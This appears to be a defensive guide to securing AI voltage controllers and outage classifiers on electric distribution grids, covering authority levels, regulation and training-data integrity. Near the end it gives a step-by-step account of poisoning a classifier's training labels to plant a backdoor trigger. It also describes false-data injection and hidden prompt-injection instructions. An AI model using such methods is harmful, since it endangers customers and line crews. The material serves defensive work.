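# Securing AI that controls voltage or detects outages on the electricity grid

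## Voltage control, outage detection and the networks they run on

Electric utilities must keep the voltage at every customer's premises within a set range and locate outages when the power fails. Conventional software and control-room staff do most of this work. Utilities are now trying machine learning for parts of it, using software that learns its behavior from data or practice instead of following rules written by an engineer. A machine-learning system is an AI controller if its output sets grid equipment or leads directly to setting it. A machine-learning system that goes wrong, whether by accident or because of an attack, can have physical effects such as overheated motors, tripped lines and repair crews sent to the wrong street.

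### The grid and its voltage

The transmission network carries bulk power over long distances at high voltage, mostly 69,000 to 765,000 volts in North America. Substations lower the voltage and feed the distribution network, whose main lines (feeders) run through towns and along roads at about 4,000 to 35,000 volts. Small transformers near the customer lower it again to the 120 and 240 volts that homes use. In many regions, an independent system operator balances supply and demand across the transmission network, while local utilities run distribution. Most of the equipment that affects customers' voltage, and most of the faults that cause their outages, are on the distribution network.

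Engineers express voltage in per unit (p.u.), as a fraction of its nominal value. The usual North American service range is 0.95 to 1.05 p.u., or 114 to 126 volts on a 120-volt service. Motors draw more current and run hot below this range, while electronics age faster and solar installations may disconnect themselves above it.

Keeping within that range would be easier if feeders carried only the power that does useful work. In an alternating-current network some power also flows back and forth between the supply and the magnetic fields of motors and transformers. This is reactive power, measured in volt-amperes reactive (VAR). It does no net work, but the current that carries it takes up room on the line and pulls the voltage down. When voltage is near nominal, the drop along a line is roughly

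ΔV ≈ R·P + X·Q

where P is the real power flowing toward the customers, Q the reactive power, and R and X the line's resistance and reactance, all in per unit. Take a feeder with R = 0.02 and X = 0.04, carrying P = 1.0 and Q = 0.5. The drop is 0.04 p.u., so a voltage of 1.02 at the substation becomes 0.98 at the far end.

Utilities have three main kinds of equipment for correcting this. A tap changer alters the ratio of a transformer in small steps, commonly 0.00625 p.u. each, to raise or lower the voltage of everything downstream. Every movement wears its mechanical parts. A capacitor bank supplies reactive power close to the customers who need it. If one supplies all 0.5 in the example, the drop halves to 0.02. Capacitor banks switch on or off in whole blocks, so they can't make fine adjustments. Smart inverters, the electronics that connect solar panels and batteries to the grid, can supply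 or absorb reactive power smoothly and within seconds.

Inverters matter because solar power can make the voltage rise along the line instead of fall. If customers on the same feeder export 0.5 at midday, P is −0.5 and the voltage rises by 0.01. A feeder that starts at 1.045 p.u. then ends at 1.055, which is outside the range. Inverters can cancel the rise by absorbing 0.25 of reactive power. Volt/VAR control coordinates taps, capacitors and inverters to keep the whole feeder in range, preferably with few tap movements and low losses.

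### One voltage-control cycle

Suppose that on a winter evening, solar output has stopped, people are plugging in electric cars, and the voltage at the end of a feeder is falling. A central control system responds in five steps.

1. Measure. SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition), the system that collects field readings and sends commands to field devices, gathers voltages, currents, tap positions and capacitor status, typically every few seconds. Smart meters add readings from customers' premises, but usually at intervals of 15 minutes or more, and often late.
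2. Estimate. Many points on a feeder have no sensor, and some readings are stale or wrong. State estimation combines the readings with a model of the network to calculate its most likely condition. Here it puts the far end at 0.94 p.u.
3. Decide. The distribution management system (DMS), the control-room software that monitors and operates the network, compares possible settings. Two tap steps up would add 0.0125 and bring the far end to about 0.9525. Switching on a capacitor bank might do more and spare the tap changer.
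4. Command. SCADA sends the chosen setting to the device's own controller, which carries it out if its local limits allow.
5. Confirm. The device reports its new position, and the next readings show whether the voltage moved as expected. If it did not, the DMS raises an alarm.

The cycle then repeats. Each decision depends on the latest readings, so false readings can cause a wrong command and then hide that command's effect.

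### One outage cycle

Outage detection starts from weaker evidence. When a tree branch falls across a side street's line and blows a fuse, the smart meters beyond the fuse lose power. Each uses a little stored energy to send a last-gasp message, a short signal that it is losing power. Some of these messages never arrive, because hundreds of meters may transmit at once and the neighboring meters that would have relayed them may have lost power too. SCADA reports that the substation's circuit breaker is still closed, because the fuse disconnects only its own side line. An ordinary fuse sends no signal of its own. The utility also starts to get calls from customers.

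Software then uses a model of the network to trace the reports upstream to the device whose opening would best explain them. If 37 of the 40 meters behind one fuse have stopped communicating and the houses on either side still have power, the fuse has probably blown, and a dispatcher sends a crew there. The crew repairs the damage and replaces the fuse, and the meters report that power is back.

If a utility has installed remotely controlled switches, it can respond to a fault on a feeder's main line with FLISR (fault location, isolation and service restoration). FLISR uses sensors along the line to find the faulted section, opens the switches on both sides of it, and re-supplies the healthy sections from a neighboring feeder with spare capacity. This can take about a minute, whereas a crew would need an hour. But if the system gets the location wrong, it can put voltage on a wire lying in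 the road, so outage detection that triggers switching deserves the same care as voltage control.

### Where machine learning enters

In the voltage cycle, machine learning can replace the "decide" step. The usual candidate is reinforcement learning, in which a controller learns by trial and reward. Training normally takes place in a simulator because no utility would let the controller experiment on customers. The controller receives the voltages, loads and equipment positions, picks the next settings, and gets a score. A typical score subtracts points for every voltage outside the allowed range, for energy lost in the lines and for each tap movement. Many thousands of simulated days produce a policy, which is a function that turns readings directly into settings. The policy runs fast because it doesn't have to search for the best settings each time. But it has learned only from the conditions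 the simulator produced and from a score that someone had to design.

Outage detection needs a classifier, a model that assigns each case to a category. Engineers train it on past events with known outcomes, so it learns which combinations of silent meters, breaker status, calls and weather meant a real outage. It outputs a probability, and someone must choose the threshold for acting on it. Raising the threshold sends fewer crews to houses that have power, but leaves more people waiting during real outages. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a review by the operator that manages about 90% of the Texas electric load, lists both uses as possibilities for the power industry, with several reinforcement-learning methods for voltage control and simpler statistical methods for predicting and classifying outages.

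Language models have a less direct role, in which they can summarize alarms, look up procedures or suggest a course of action to an operator. One example is eGridGPT, from the National Laboratory of the Rockies (NLR), formerly the National Renewable Energy Laboratory. NLR's *NAE Generative AI for Grid Operations* (2025) describes a system that combines language models with grid simulations and visual displays to give control-room operators recommendations. Its intended uses include automating outage studies and handling floods of alarms, which the slides put at 1,000 an hour. Checking suggestions in a simulation is a sensible precaution because a language model has no built-in representation of power flow. ERCOT includes this limitation among its reasons for keeping such models in a supporting role, along with their probabilistic output and security weaknesses.

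### What operators use today

It matters a great deal whether an AI system is advisory, meaning it recommends actions for a person to take, or closed-loop, meaning it sends commands without waiting for approval. Most public examples from 2025 and 2026 are advisory, and many have little to do with voltage or faults.

In August 2025 ERCOT was using machine learning to forecast how much charge Texas's batteries hold and how much power large flexible customers will draw. Market analysts use the forecasts, which cover two hours to a week ahead. Another tool, for finding the errors behind odd market prices, was still in development, and a rule-based system was being used in the meantime. ERCOT listed language-model advice to operators only as a potential use. The obstacles it lists are incomplete and scattered data, staff who know power systems better than machine learning, and limits on cloud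 computing under NERC CIP, the mandatory cybersecurity standards for the North American bulk power system.

The California Independent System Operator (California ISO) went further with language models, but only in a pilot. Smart Energy International's *California ISO pilots OATI's generative AI platform purpose-built for the energy industry* announced it in July 2025 as a tool for "outage management". *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management*, by Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan, two of the operator's own staff, describes the task as coordinating planned maintenance, when equipment is deliberately taken out of service, so it does not involve finding faults. Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO's AI outage management pilot* quotes one of the people behind it as saying, "We're not really doing predictions here." It also reports that the developers spent several months in listening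 sessions with more than 200 grid operators before tailoring the models to California ISO's past outages, vocabulary and procedures.

The closest case to voltage control is in smart meters, at the edge of the network. The company Utilidata has put an Nvidia chip with its own software inside the meters, where it samples the electrical signal 32,000 times a second. According to Utility Dive's early 2025 survey of the field, a real-world demonstration studied by the University of Michigan and Utilidata itself found that utilities could use the chip to steady the voltage swings caused by electric-car charging. But Utilidata's vice president for product said that utilities mostly could not yet act on the suggestions such software makes, because they lacked the necessary communications and other technology. The survey found more modest results in ordinary use. Avista, a utility in the northwestern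 United States, used software to identify which appliance had caused a high bill, and cut service calls about such bills by 27% within a year.

More recent reporting suggests that similar uses are spreading. *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand* (Wilden, 2026) found utilities applying AI to demand forecasts and maintenance priorities, with poor auditability holding back other uses. One expert told Wilden that few utilities could trace afterwards which data an AI system had used, what it did and why. *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI* (King, 2026) lists facility inspections, outage modeling and customer service as uses in that state. State regulators have begun to audit this use, and they believe it creates new risks for critical infrastructure, according to *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in 'growing dependency'* (Walton, 2026). *AI Is Usually Cast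 as a Grid Burden* (Larson, 2026) describes US Energy Department funding for tools that support grid operators in real time, which would bring AI closer to use in the control room.

None of these cases involves a learned policy that routinely moves tap changers in closed loop, though some utility may be running one without publicity. A buyer whose vendor calls the technology proven should ask which utility uses it, on how many feeders, and whether a person approves the commands.

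### Operational technology and the Purdue levels

Operational technology (OT) is the computers and devices that monitor or control physical equipment, as opposed to the information technology (IT) of the office. OT and IT share much of the same hardware and software but have different priorities. A utility cannot take voltage control offline for an evening to install a security update, as an office can with its email, and some of the utility's field devices have been running for decades. OT also raises concerns about safety, meaning protection from physical harm. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) distinguishes safety from security, which is the protection of information and the systems that hold it. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency wrote that guidance with eight other agencies, and together they represent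 seven countries.

Engineers often use the Purdue model to describe how OT and IT fit together, in levels from the physical process up to the business. For each level, the table lists typical grid equipment and the AI uses that CISA gives.

| Level | On a distribution grid | AI uses in the CISA guidance |
|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Voltage sensors, switches, the tap-changing mechanism | Source of data for training models and spotting deviations |
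| 1: local controllers | Regulator and capacitor controllers, remote terminal units | Small pre-trained models for local anomaly detection, load balancing or holding a safe state |
| 2: local supervisory | SCADA, operators' screens | Early warning of equipment trouble |
| 3: site-wide supervisory | DMS, stores of past readings | Predicting maintenance needs; recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5: enterprise and business | Billing, customer service, office systems | Language models and agents for office work; analysis of combined OT and IT data |

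A policy that controls voltage across a whole feeder belongs at level 3 beside the DMS, and its commands travel down through levels 2 and 1. A small policy that controls a single regulator could run at level 1. According to the guidance, language models are likely to be used mostly at levels 4 and 5, on data exported from the OT network. A model that advises operators, such as eGridGPT, would sit closer to the equipment, at level 3.

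Outage classifiers are hard to place in the network because they use data from both OT and IT. A classifier at level 3 receives breaker status from SCADA at level 2, but customer calls, and at many utilities meter messages, arrive through office systems. To handle data that crosses between OT and IT, security engineers divide the network into zones, which are groups of systems with the same security needs, and connect them only through controlled links called conduits.

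### Four routes of attack

An attacker can reach these systems through their measurements, the model and its training data, the surrounding software and network, or people and suppliers.

False data injection is the attack most specific to control systems. The attacker alters readings so that the system acts on a false picture of the grid. If the voltage at the far end of a feeder is 1.02 p.u. but the altered reading is 0.94, a controller working as designed might respond with six tap steps, which add 0.0375. The real voltage is then 1.0575, above the limit, while the altered reading, if it moves by the same amount, is 0.9775, within limits. An attacker can also mislead an outage detector by faking last-gasp messages or blocking real ones.

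Attacks on the model can start long before it goes into service. Someone who can change the training records may make a classifier miss outages on a particular feeder, and someone who can change the simulator may make a voltage-control policy act wrongly only under rare conditions. Replacing or editing the finished model file has the same effect without the wait for training. Stored data are also a target, and CISA warns that collecting operational data in one place, as training requires, can help an attacker plan a more precise attack on the equipment.

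A more ordinary way to attack the AI is through the software and network around it. An intruder who takes over the account an AI controller uses to send commands can issue commands directly, however good the model is. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks* (2026), a public warning of December 5, reports that attackers are hijacking such machine accounts and access tokens because activity from these accounts and tokens blends into normal operations. It recommends short-lived credentials with narrow permissions.

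People and suppliers probably deserve more attention than they get. A vendor may have remote access for maintenance, or ship an update that someone has tampered with. Staff may fall for a forged email, or may have relied on the AI for so long that they no longer notice its errors. Language models add a risk from outside documents. The FBI describes attackers hiding instructions in emails, vendor invoices and customer tickets, which an AI tool then reads and follows. It advises that any internal system that reads untrusted material should be unable to change system settings unless a person validates the change. This applies to a control-room assistant that reads contractors' maintenance requests.

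### The threat in late 2026

The same warning dates the current wave of AI-enabled attacks to at least October 2026 and says it has hit organizations worldwide in several critical infrastructure sectors. (The warning uses the term "super intelligence" because an executive order prescribes it for artificial intelligence, as Skinner (2026) explains in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*.) Attackers use agent software, notably a framework known as ARTEX, to automate an intrusion from the first scan to the theft of data. Skinner also reports that CISA had responded to "numerous" such attacks on federal, state and local bodies and on infrastructure organizations. The technical traces that the FBI lists are of password guessing and of probing web applications and login services. Such intrusion into IT falls far short of controlling a tap changer, but an intruder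 in the office network is already on one side of every connection to OT.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) gave a similar account on November 24. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agency had seen more of these attacks since September, that none of the weaknesses involved was new, and that established good practice would prevent nearly all of the attacks. The tools are fast, cheap and exhaustive, but for now they are also noisy and easy to detect. NCSC's November release, *Cyber chief*, forecasts AI-powered attacks on the country's critical infrastructure within two years. Its December post, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, argues that progress in the most advanced models changes the risk for every organization.

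These attacks are fast, and the FBI advises organizations to automate containment steps such as revoking credentials and isolating affected systems. At a utility, isolating an AI voltage controller may leave taps and capacitors at their last settings while the load on the feeder keeps changing. Automatic containment is safe there only if conventional or manual control is ready to take over immediately.

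## Deciding what the AI may do, and which rules apply

A utility has to know what its AI can do before it can plan a fallback. It should first list every AI component and record what each can read and command. It should then write down the worst thing each could do, ask whether a conventional method would work instead, and only then assign a level of authority. This is best done before buying anything, because a system that only advises needs much less separation and testing than one that operates equipment.

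### Listing the AI and what it can reach

Some AI arrives inside products the utility buys, so a list of its own AI projects is a poor starting point. CISA notes that some OT devices now come with built-in AI, which may need an internet connection to work. An upgrade to the DMS might add a load forecast, or a meter supplier might add an outage classifier, without the utility asking for either. The utility therefore has to ask the supplier of each product on its OT network whether the product contains a model, where the model runs and whether the utility can turn it off.

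Each entry should show what the component can read and what it can command. Account permissions are better evidence of this than the product description, which covers only what the vendor meant the component to do. CISA also advises listing whatever relies on the AI, which can reveal that a component controls equipment indirectly. For example, a load forecast has no permission to command anything, but it becomes an AI controller if a conventional volt/VAR program uses it to schedule capacitor banks. A bad forecast will then cause the program to switch the banks at the wrong hours.

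The list also goes out of date quickly. *AI Change Control and NERC CIP*, from the security consultancy Ampyx Cyber, points out that vendors add features to installed software and switch model versions without changing the product name, often with no request from the utility. It proposes reopening the review when an AI tool gains permissions or connections, when its model changes, or when someone changes the point at which a person approves its actions. For these reviews to happen, each entry on the list needs a named owner.

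### The worst command and the worst omission

The next step is to assume that an attacker chooses the component's output and to write down the most harmful result its permissions allow, leaving the question of how likely this is for later.

An AI policy that controls a voltage regulator can do harm in three ways. The regulator is a transformer with a tap changer, which typically has 16 steps of 0.00625 p.u. on each side of neutral, so it can raise or lower the voltage by up to 0.10 p.u. If the voltage is 1.02 p.u. with the tap at neutral, the worst command raises it to 1.12 p.u., or about 134 volts on a 120-volt service. The worst omission is failing to act when the voltage at the far end of the feeder falls to 0.94 p.u. on a winter evening. The policy can also wear out the tap changer by moving it up and down all day, even if the voltage stays in range.

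Shared accounts can greatly increase the harm an AI could do. If a policy meant only to adjust voltage sends its commands through a SCADA account that also has permission to open the feeder's circuit breaker, its worst command could cause a blackout. Removing that permission is probably the cheapest safety measure available.

The worst harm an outage classifier can cause depends on how its output is used. If a dispatcher reads it, the worst result is that the classifier marks a real outage as false and leaves, say, 40 houses without power until enough residents call. If the output feeds an automated fault location, isolation, and service restoration (FLISR) system, the worst result is that the system energizes a fallen wire.

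### Whether a conventional method would do

CISA advises owners to consider whether an established capability meets the need before turning to AI. Voltage control has many established options. Regulators and capacitor banks have their own controllers, smart inverters can follow a fixed curve that sets reactive power according to local voltage, and a DMS can search for good settings using a model of the network. Machine learning is easier to justify where the network model is poor, or where so many inverters need coordinating that the search takes too long.

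To make a fair comparison, the utility must choose its measure in advance. The CISA guidance gives the hypothetical example of an AI system that predicts generator failures 30 days ahead. The owner must first state the targets, including 25% less downtime and 15% lower maintenance costs, and require that the system be secure and rarely raise false alarms. A voltage project could measure hours outside the allowed voltage range, tap movements and energy losses over the same recorded year.

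The benefit of an AI controller should be measured against the best conventional control. Suppose a feeder's voltage is out of range for 120 hours a year, better capacitor settings would cut that to 15, and an AI controller would cut it to 10. The AI therefore prevents only five more hours a year than better settings would, which may not justify the cost of the staff and security it needs.

### Four levels of authority

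An advisory AI cannot send commands, so a person who accepts its suggestion enters the command separately. At the operator-approval level, the AI prepares the command and other software sends it once a person agrees. An AI that is automatic within limits sends commands by itself, but conventional software enforces the limits. An AI that is automatic without limits can send any command its account permits. Only the two automatic levels are closed-loop.

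Advisory and operator-approved systems look similar to an operator, but they differ in security because operator approval requires a working path from the AI to the equipment. An intruder who gets around the approval step can use that path, so the software that checks for approval has to run outside the AI, under an account the AI cannot use.

The table shows how part of a finished inventory might look. The entries are illustrative.

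| AI component | Can read | Can command | Worst command or omission | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volt/VAR policy beside the DMS | SCADA and meter voltages | Taps, capacitors, inverter settings | Full tap travel the wrong way; no action as voltage falls | Automatic within limits |
| Load forecast inside the DMS | Past load, weather | Nothing directly, but capacitor schedules follow it | Capacitors switched at the wrong hours on many feeders | Automatic within limits |
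| Outage classifier for dispatchers | Last-gasp messages, breaker status, calls | Nothing | A real outage marked as false | Advisory |
| Outage classifier that feeds FLISR | The same, plus line sensors | Feeder switches, through FLISR | Voltage on a fallen wire | Operator-approved |
| Language-model assistant | Alarms, procedures, maintenance requests | Nothing | Advice that a live line is dead | Advisory |

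Few, if any, voltage or outage tasks require letting the AI act automatically without limits, because limits wide enough for normal operation barely reduce its usefulness.

### The argument over human approval

The voluntary CISA guidance, from nine agencies, advises limiting AI's active control of operational technology without a human in the loop. It warns that when AI directly influences control, problems can escalate before operators notice them. It also says that regular involvement keeps operators' skills in practice for an emergency.

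The guidance is firmer on language models, which it says "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions", because they can produce plausible falsehoods. Deciding whether a line is dead and safe to touch is a safety decision. The FBI's recent warning about instructions hidden in documents is a separate reason to keep to this rule, even though language models have become considerably more capable since December 2025.

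The main argument against having an operator approve every action is that there would be too many to review carefully. Suppose a controller reviews 200 feeders every five minutes, which makes 2,400 decisions an hour. If one in ten leads to a command, an operator must approve 240 commands an hour, or one every 15 seconds. If each takes 30 seconds to consider, the work would occupy two people full time. In practice one person would click through them, and the utility would be recording approvals that involved very little judgment.

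Human approval may also fail to stop an attack, because an operator who sees the same altered readings as the AI will probably approve the wrong command. The operator adds protection only if they have independent evidence, such as a reading from a second sensor or a report from a crew on site.

Sorting the actions by speed resolves some of the disagreement. Inverters that must respond within seconds already do so by following their own local curves, without an operator or a central AI. An AI system could propose new curves each season, and an engineer would have time to review them. The hard cases are tap changes and capacitor switching, which fall between these two speeds and happen every few minutes across hundreds of feeders.

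### Whether limits satisfy both sides

For those movements, automatic action within limits looks like a reasonable compromise, and the guidance allows for it. Where AI actively updates control logic, CISA suggests using safety thresholds, alternative sensors or changes of state to decide when a person steps in. If one command in twenty reaches such a threshold, the 240 approvals an hour fall to 12, few enough for an operator to think about each one.

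Limiting how far the AI may move a tap contains the harm much better than limiting only how fast it may do so. In the false-reading attack described earlier, the true voltage was 1.02, and the controller raised the tap by six steps, which took the voltage to 1.0575. If the AI may move a tap no more than two steps from the position an operator last approved, the voltage stops at 1.0325, which is still in range, and the third step needs approval. With only a speed limit of two steps every 15 minutes, the controller could make all six steps within half an hour.

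Even with the two-step limit, an attacker can push the true voltage from 1.045 to 1.0575, so the utility also needs a voltage ceiling based on a measurement the attacker has not altered. A limit on commands also cannot catch a controller that fails to raise a low voltage, because there is no command to reject, so the utility needs a separate low-voltage alarm. Limits on single devices can still allow a dangerous combined change. If a controller may change the output of each of 40 battery sites by 4 MW, it can move 160 MW at once without breaking any site's limit, so the fleet needs its own limit.

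With those additions, automatic action within limits addresses both concerns for tap, capacitor and inverter settings, where a small wrong change does little damage and the next change can reverse it. It does not address them for switching that could put voltage on a fallen wire, because one wrong command could kill someone. An AI system's estimate of the fault's location should not override the fixed rules of conventional FLISR, and a person should approve the switching if that estimate would change which switch closes. People should also approve any change to the limits, because limits that the AI can widen on its own do not effectively restrict it.

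### How NERC CIP rates a system

None of the steps so far is a legal requirement in itself, but the NERC CIP standards are mandatory. In the United States, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them and can enforce them. The standards protect the bulk electric system (BES), which generally means equipment at 100,000 volts or more.

Most of the equipment that controls customers' voltage falls outside the Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards. FERC's *Lessons Learned from Commission-Led CIP Reliability Audits* (2025) notes that the federal law behind the standards excludes facilities used in local distribution. The standards will usually not apply to a voltage regulator on a 12,000-volt feeder or to the AI that adjusts it. Exceptions include a common control system that can automatically disconnect 300 MW or more of customers' load under a required load-shedding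 program.

Where the standards apply, CIP-002 determines how strict they are. The utility rates its systems as high, medium or low impact according to the harm their loss or misuse could do to the grid, and each rating has its own set of controls. A device is included in these ratings if its failure or misuse would, within 15 minutes, adversely affect equipment that the BES depends on. The utility cannot exclude a device on the grounds that backup equipment would prevent the harm.

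An AI system that commands large generators would meet that test, while a tool that predicts maintenance needs usually would not. But a device connected inside the same electronic security perimeter as a rated system takes the highest rating found there, even if it controls nothing. A forecasting model on a spare server can therefore become subject to the full set of medium-impact requirements if the server is connected inside a perimeter where the highest rating is medium.

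Most rated systems are low impact and have fewer requirements. This worries regulators because an attacker could strike many of these systems together. FERC's *Order No. 918; Critical Infrastructure Protection Reliability Standard CIP-003-11* (2026) approved new controls for low-impact systems to authenticate remote users, protect their credentials in transit, and detect malicious communications. Two commenters objected that detecting an intruder achieves little without a duty to respond. FERC declined to add that duty, noting that the standard already requires incident response plans and that NERC is working on further guidance.

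### Forty small sites under one controller

The same concern about adding up small parts applies to a single AI controller. Suppose a company runs 40 sites of 40 MW each, all in one interconnection, which is a region whose generators run in step with one another. It installs a controller that adjusts their reactive power to support voltage. No site looks important alone, but together they can produce

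40 × 40 MW = 1,600 MW

which is more than a large nuclear reactor.

Under CIP-002-5.1a, the version of CIP-002 in force, a control center that operates generation is medium impact if the generators it serves total at least 1,500 MW within a single interconnection. Each site counts at its highest net capability over the preceding 12 calendar months. The 40 sites total 1,600 MW, 100 MW above the threshold. With only 37 of them, the total would be 1,480 MW and the control center would not meet this criterion. The AI is meant to change only reactive power, but that doesn't affect the result because the criterion is based on the capacity that the control center operates.

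Whether a site belongs to the BES also depends on its type. According to Ampyx Cyber's *FERC 2026 CIP Audit Findings*, a single generating unit above 20 megavolt-amperes (MVA) belongs if it connects at 100,000 volts or more. A solar, wind or battery plant connected at that voltage belongs only if it totals more than 75 MVA. Forty solar plants of 40 MW each would therefore fall outside the BES, although forty gas turbines of the same size could each be part of it.

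In its 2025 audit report, FERC's staff said that generation outside the BES still counts toward the 1,500 MW threshold, including small resources on the distribution network. They had found companies running more than 500 such resources, totaling over 1,700 MVA, and some companies had left them out of the sum. But the staff were describing control centers that ran both BES and non-BES generation, and staff reports do not bind the Commission. The definition of a control center also refers to operating personnel who monitor and control the BES at two or more locations, so a fleet made up entirely of small solar plants and run by unattended software does not clearly fit it. The company should get a written view from its regional reliability organization, and meanwhile it would be sensible to build the controller to the medium-impact standard.

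Companies have made a version of this mistake. In October 2026 FERC's staff reported two arrangements in which a parent company or shared contractor controlled generation for several registered operators from one control center. According to Ampyx Cyber, each operator rated its own systems low impact, and none had a process for checking the combined total, which met the medium-impact criteria. FERC did not blame AI, but a vendor that runs one AI controller for many plant owners would create the same situation, and each owner's paperwork could look correct. The report also discussed how AI tools can give access to protected systems.

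The 1,500 MW threshold looks stable for now. Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Approves Virtualization CIP Reliability Standards and Definitions* (2026) says the next group of CIP standards will start in 2028. FERC's *Order Approving Reliability Standard CIP-002-8* (2026) approved a successor to the rating standard, to take effect no earlier than that group. The successor changes how utilities rate transmission control centers and widens the definition of a control center to cover more transmission owners, but the order describes no change to the threshold.

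### State and European rules

State regulators oversee the distribution networks that CIP doesn't cover, and New York's has gone furthest in asking utilities about AI. On September 17, 2026, the state's Public Service Commission ordered 12 electric, gas and water utilities, including Con Edison and National Grid, to report every use of AI in their operations. Ampyx Cyber's *New York Utility AI Inventory Order* explains that each report must describe the system, its purpose and the level of human oversight. A second filing must set out how the utility governs its AI, including how it is tested before deployment and how it can be overridden. Both filings were due on November 16 unless a utility obtained an extension.

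A utility that has made the inventory described above has most of those answers. The order does not forbid any use of AI or set a required level of authority, but the Commission will review each utility's practices against its legal duty to provide safe and reliable service. A staff member who presented the order called it "step zero". The Commission's chair said utilities would file reports twice a year, but the order requires only the two filings. Arizona's regulator opened a broader inquiry in March 2026 and scheduled a workshop for October.

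The European Union's AI Act of 2024 classes as high-risk any AI system intended as a safety component in the management and operation of electricity supply. Its preamble describes these components as systems that directly protect the physical integrity of infrastructure, or people and property, but that the infrastructure does not need in order to function. By that description, AI that stops FLISR from energizing a damaged line would probably qualify, but a voltage policy that only reduces losses might not. The Act's formal definition also includes components whose failure endangers health, safety or property, so a utility whose worst-command analysis shows such a danger would be unwise to assume that its system is exempt.

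The supplier of a high-risk system must manage risks, document the system and design it so that people can oversee and stop it. The utility must keep the system's logs for at least six months and assign competent people to oversee it. The Act does not require a person to approve each action, so automatic control within limits remains possible.

As adopted, the Act applied these duties from August 2, 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2, 2027 at the latest for this category. A European utility should therefore take its deadline from the current consolidated text of the Act rather than from a vendor's summary.

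## Building or buying the AI system securely

Once a utility has decided what an AI system may command, it can write down the requirements the system must meet before anyone installs it. Developers then gather training data, train the model in a simulator, assemble the software and sign a release. An attacker who compromises any of these steps can plant a fault that ordinary testing will probably miss. The same precautions apply whether the utility or a vendor does the work, but a utility that buys a system must use the contract to obtain evidence that the vendor took them.

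### Requirements that a release can fail

A requirement such as "the controller shall be secure" is useless because no release can fail it. CISA's fictional generator project, which sets targets for downtime and cost, has a better requirement. Data collection must use no more than 80% of the network's bandwidth, which an engineer can measure. The project also requires false alarms to be "rare", but nobody can test that until "rare" is defined with a number.

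Most of the required values for a voltage controller can be based on the conventional baseline and the limits of the equipment. If better capacitor settings alone would leave a feeder's voltage out of range for 15 hours a year, the AI might have to keep that to 12 hours or fewer. If a tap changer needs an overhaul after 100,000 movements, a limit of 20 a day allows nearly 14 years of use before the overhaul. Security requirements need values too. For example, the controller must refuse to load a release if a tester has changed a single byte of any file. The utility should set all these values before it sees any results, because it is easy to find reasons to accept a result after seeing it.

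### Where the training data came from

A voltage policy learns from load and solar histories, tap and capacitor logs, and a network model that gives line lengths and wire sizes. An outage classifier also needs past events labeled with what actually happened, and those labels usually come from dispatchers' notes and repair reports. For each dataset, the developer should record the system it came from, the dates it covers, who extracted it and how they cleaned it.

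The developer then computes a hash of each file, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters even one character. The hashes belong where people who can edit the data cannot reach them. A matching hash shows that the file has not changed since the developer computed the hash, but it does not detect earlier changes, so the best time to compute it is at extraction, before the file passes through a contractor's laptop.

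Independent records can expose some earlier tampering. Customers' metered energy plus estimated losses should roughly equal the energy the substation recorded for the feeder. An event labeled as a false alarm should have no matching repair record.

CISA advises owners to keep training data under their own control and to know who can view or change it, including vendor staff working remotely or abroad. It also warns that a model can retain traces of the readings used to train it, so voltage data that would normally lose its value within hours may stay exposed for years. The trained model file therefore needs the same protection as the data.

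### The simulator and the real feeder

A policy trained in a simulator learns the simulator's errors. Suppose the network model gives a feeder R = 0.02 and X = 0.04, but the real reactance is 0.06 because a crew rebuilt part of the line and nobody updated the map. When demand is low, customers draw P = 0.2 and Q = 0.1 while a capacitor bank still supplies 0.5 of reactive power, so the net Q is −0.4. The substation voltage is 1.035 p.u.

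Simulated: 1.035 − (0.02 × 0.2 + 0.04 × −0.4) = 1.047

Real: 1.035 − (0.02 × 0.2 + 0.06 × −0.4) = 1.055

In training, the policy learned to leave the capacitor on when demand is low because this kept the voltage within limits. On the real feeder, the same action pushes the voltage above the upper limit, even without an attacker.

To measure the gap, engineers can replay a recorded year of loads, tap positions and capacitor states through the simulator and compare its voltages with the recorded readings. A reasonable acceptance threshold is for 95% of simulated voltages to fall within 0.005 p.u. of the readings, a little less than one tap step. The wrong reactance above causes an error of 0.008 p.u., so the test should expose it if such hours are common. The engineers should use a year they did not use to tune the simulator.

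Some error will remain, so developers often use domain randomization, which varies line values, loads and communication delays at random during training. The policy then has to work across a range of feeders instead of one idealized feeder. This makes it more tolerant of error, but it usually performs somewhat worse on any particular feeder.

### How a backdoor gets into a model

Poisoning means altering training data so that the model learns something wrong. A crude version makes an outage classifier miss events on one feeder, and measuring accuracy separately for each feeder would probably reveal it. A backdoor, which is harder to find, is a hidden association between a pattern in the inputs, called the trigger, and an output the attacker has chosen. It could arise in an outage classifier as follows.

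1. The attacker gains write access to the training records, perhaps through the contractor who cleans them.
2. The attacker picks a pattern that real events rarely show, such as an odd value from one line sensor.
3. They add the pattern to a small share of the real outages and relabel those as false alarms.
4. During training, the model adjusts itself to match the labels. The pattern goes with "false alarm" every time, so the model learns that link as well as the genuine ones.
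5. The utility tests the model on ordinary events. None contains the pattern, and the model scores well.
6. Months later the attacker alters that sensor's reading during a real outage, and the classifier dismisses it.

An attacker who plants a backdoor during training usually needs access again to trigger it once the system is in service, so protecting live measurements also blocks many backdoors. It does not block those triggered by naturally occurring conditions, such as a rare combination of load and solar output.

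Ordinary tests miss backdoors because triggers are rare. Suppose a trigger requires three readings to be in certain ranges at once, and each reading is in its range 1% of the time. If the readings vary independently, this happens on average once in a million time steps. A year of five-minute steps has 105,120, so replaying a full year of data has only about a 10% chance of hitting the trigger. Some triggers are sequences that unfold over several time steps, so a test that feeds the model isolated snapshots could never set them off. *BehaviorGuard* (2026), which proposes a defense for reinforcement-learning controllers, distinguishes these from instant triggers and gives an example four time steps long.

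### Backdoors in simulated grids

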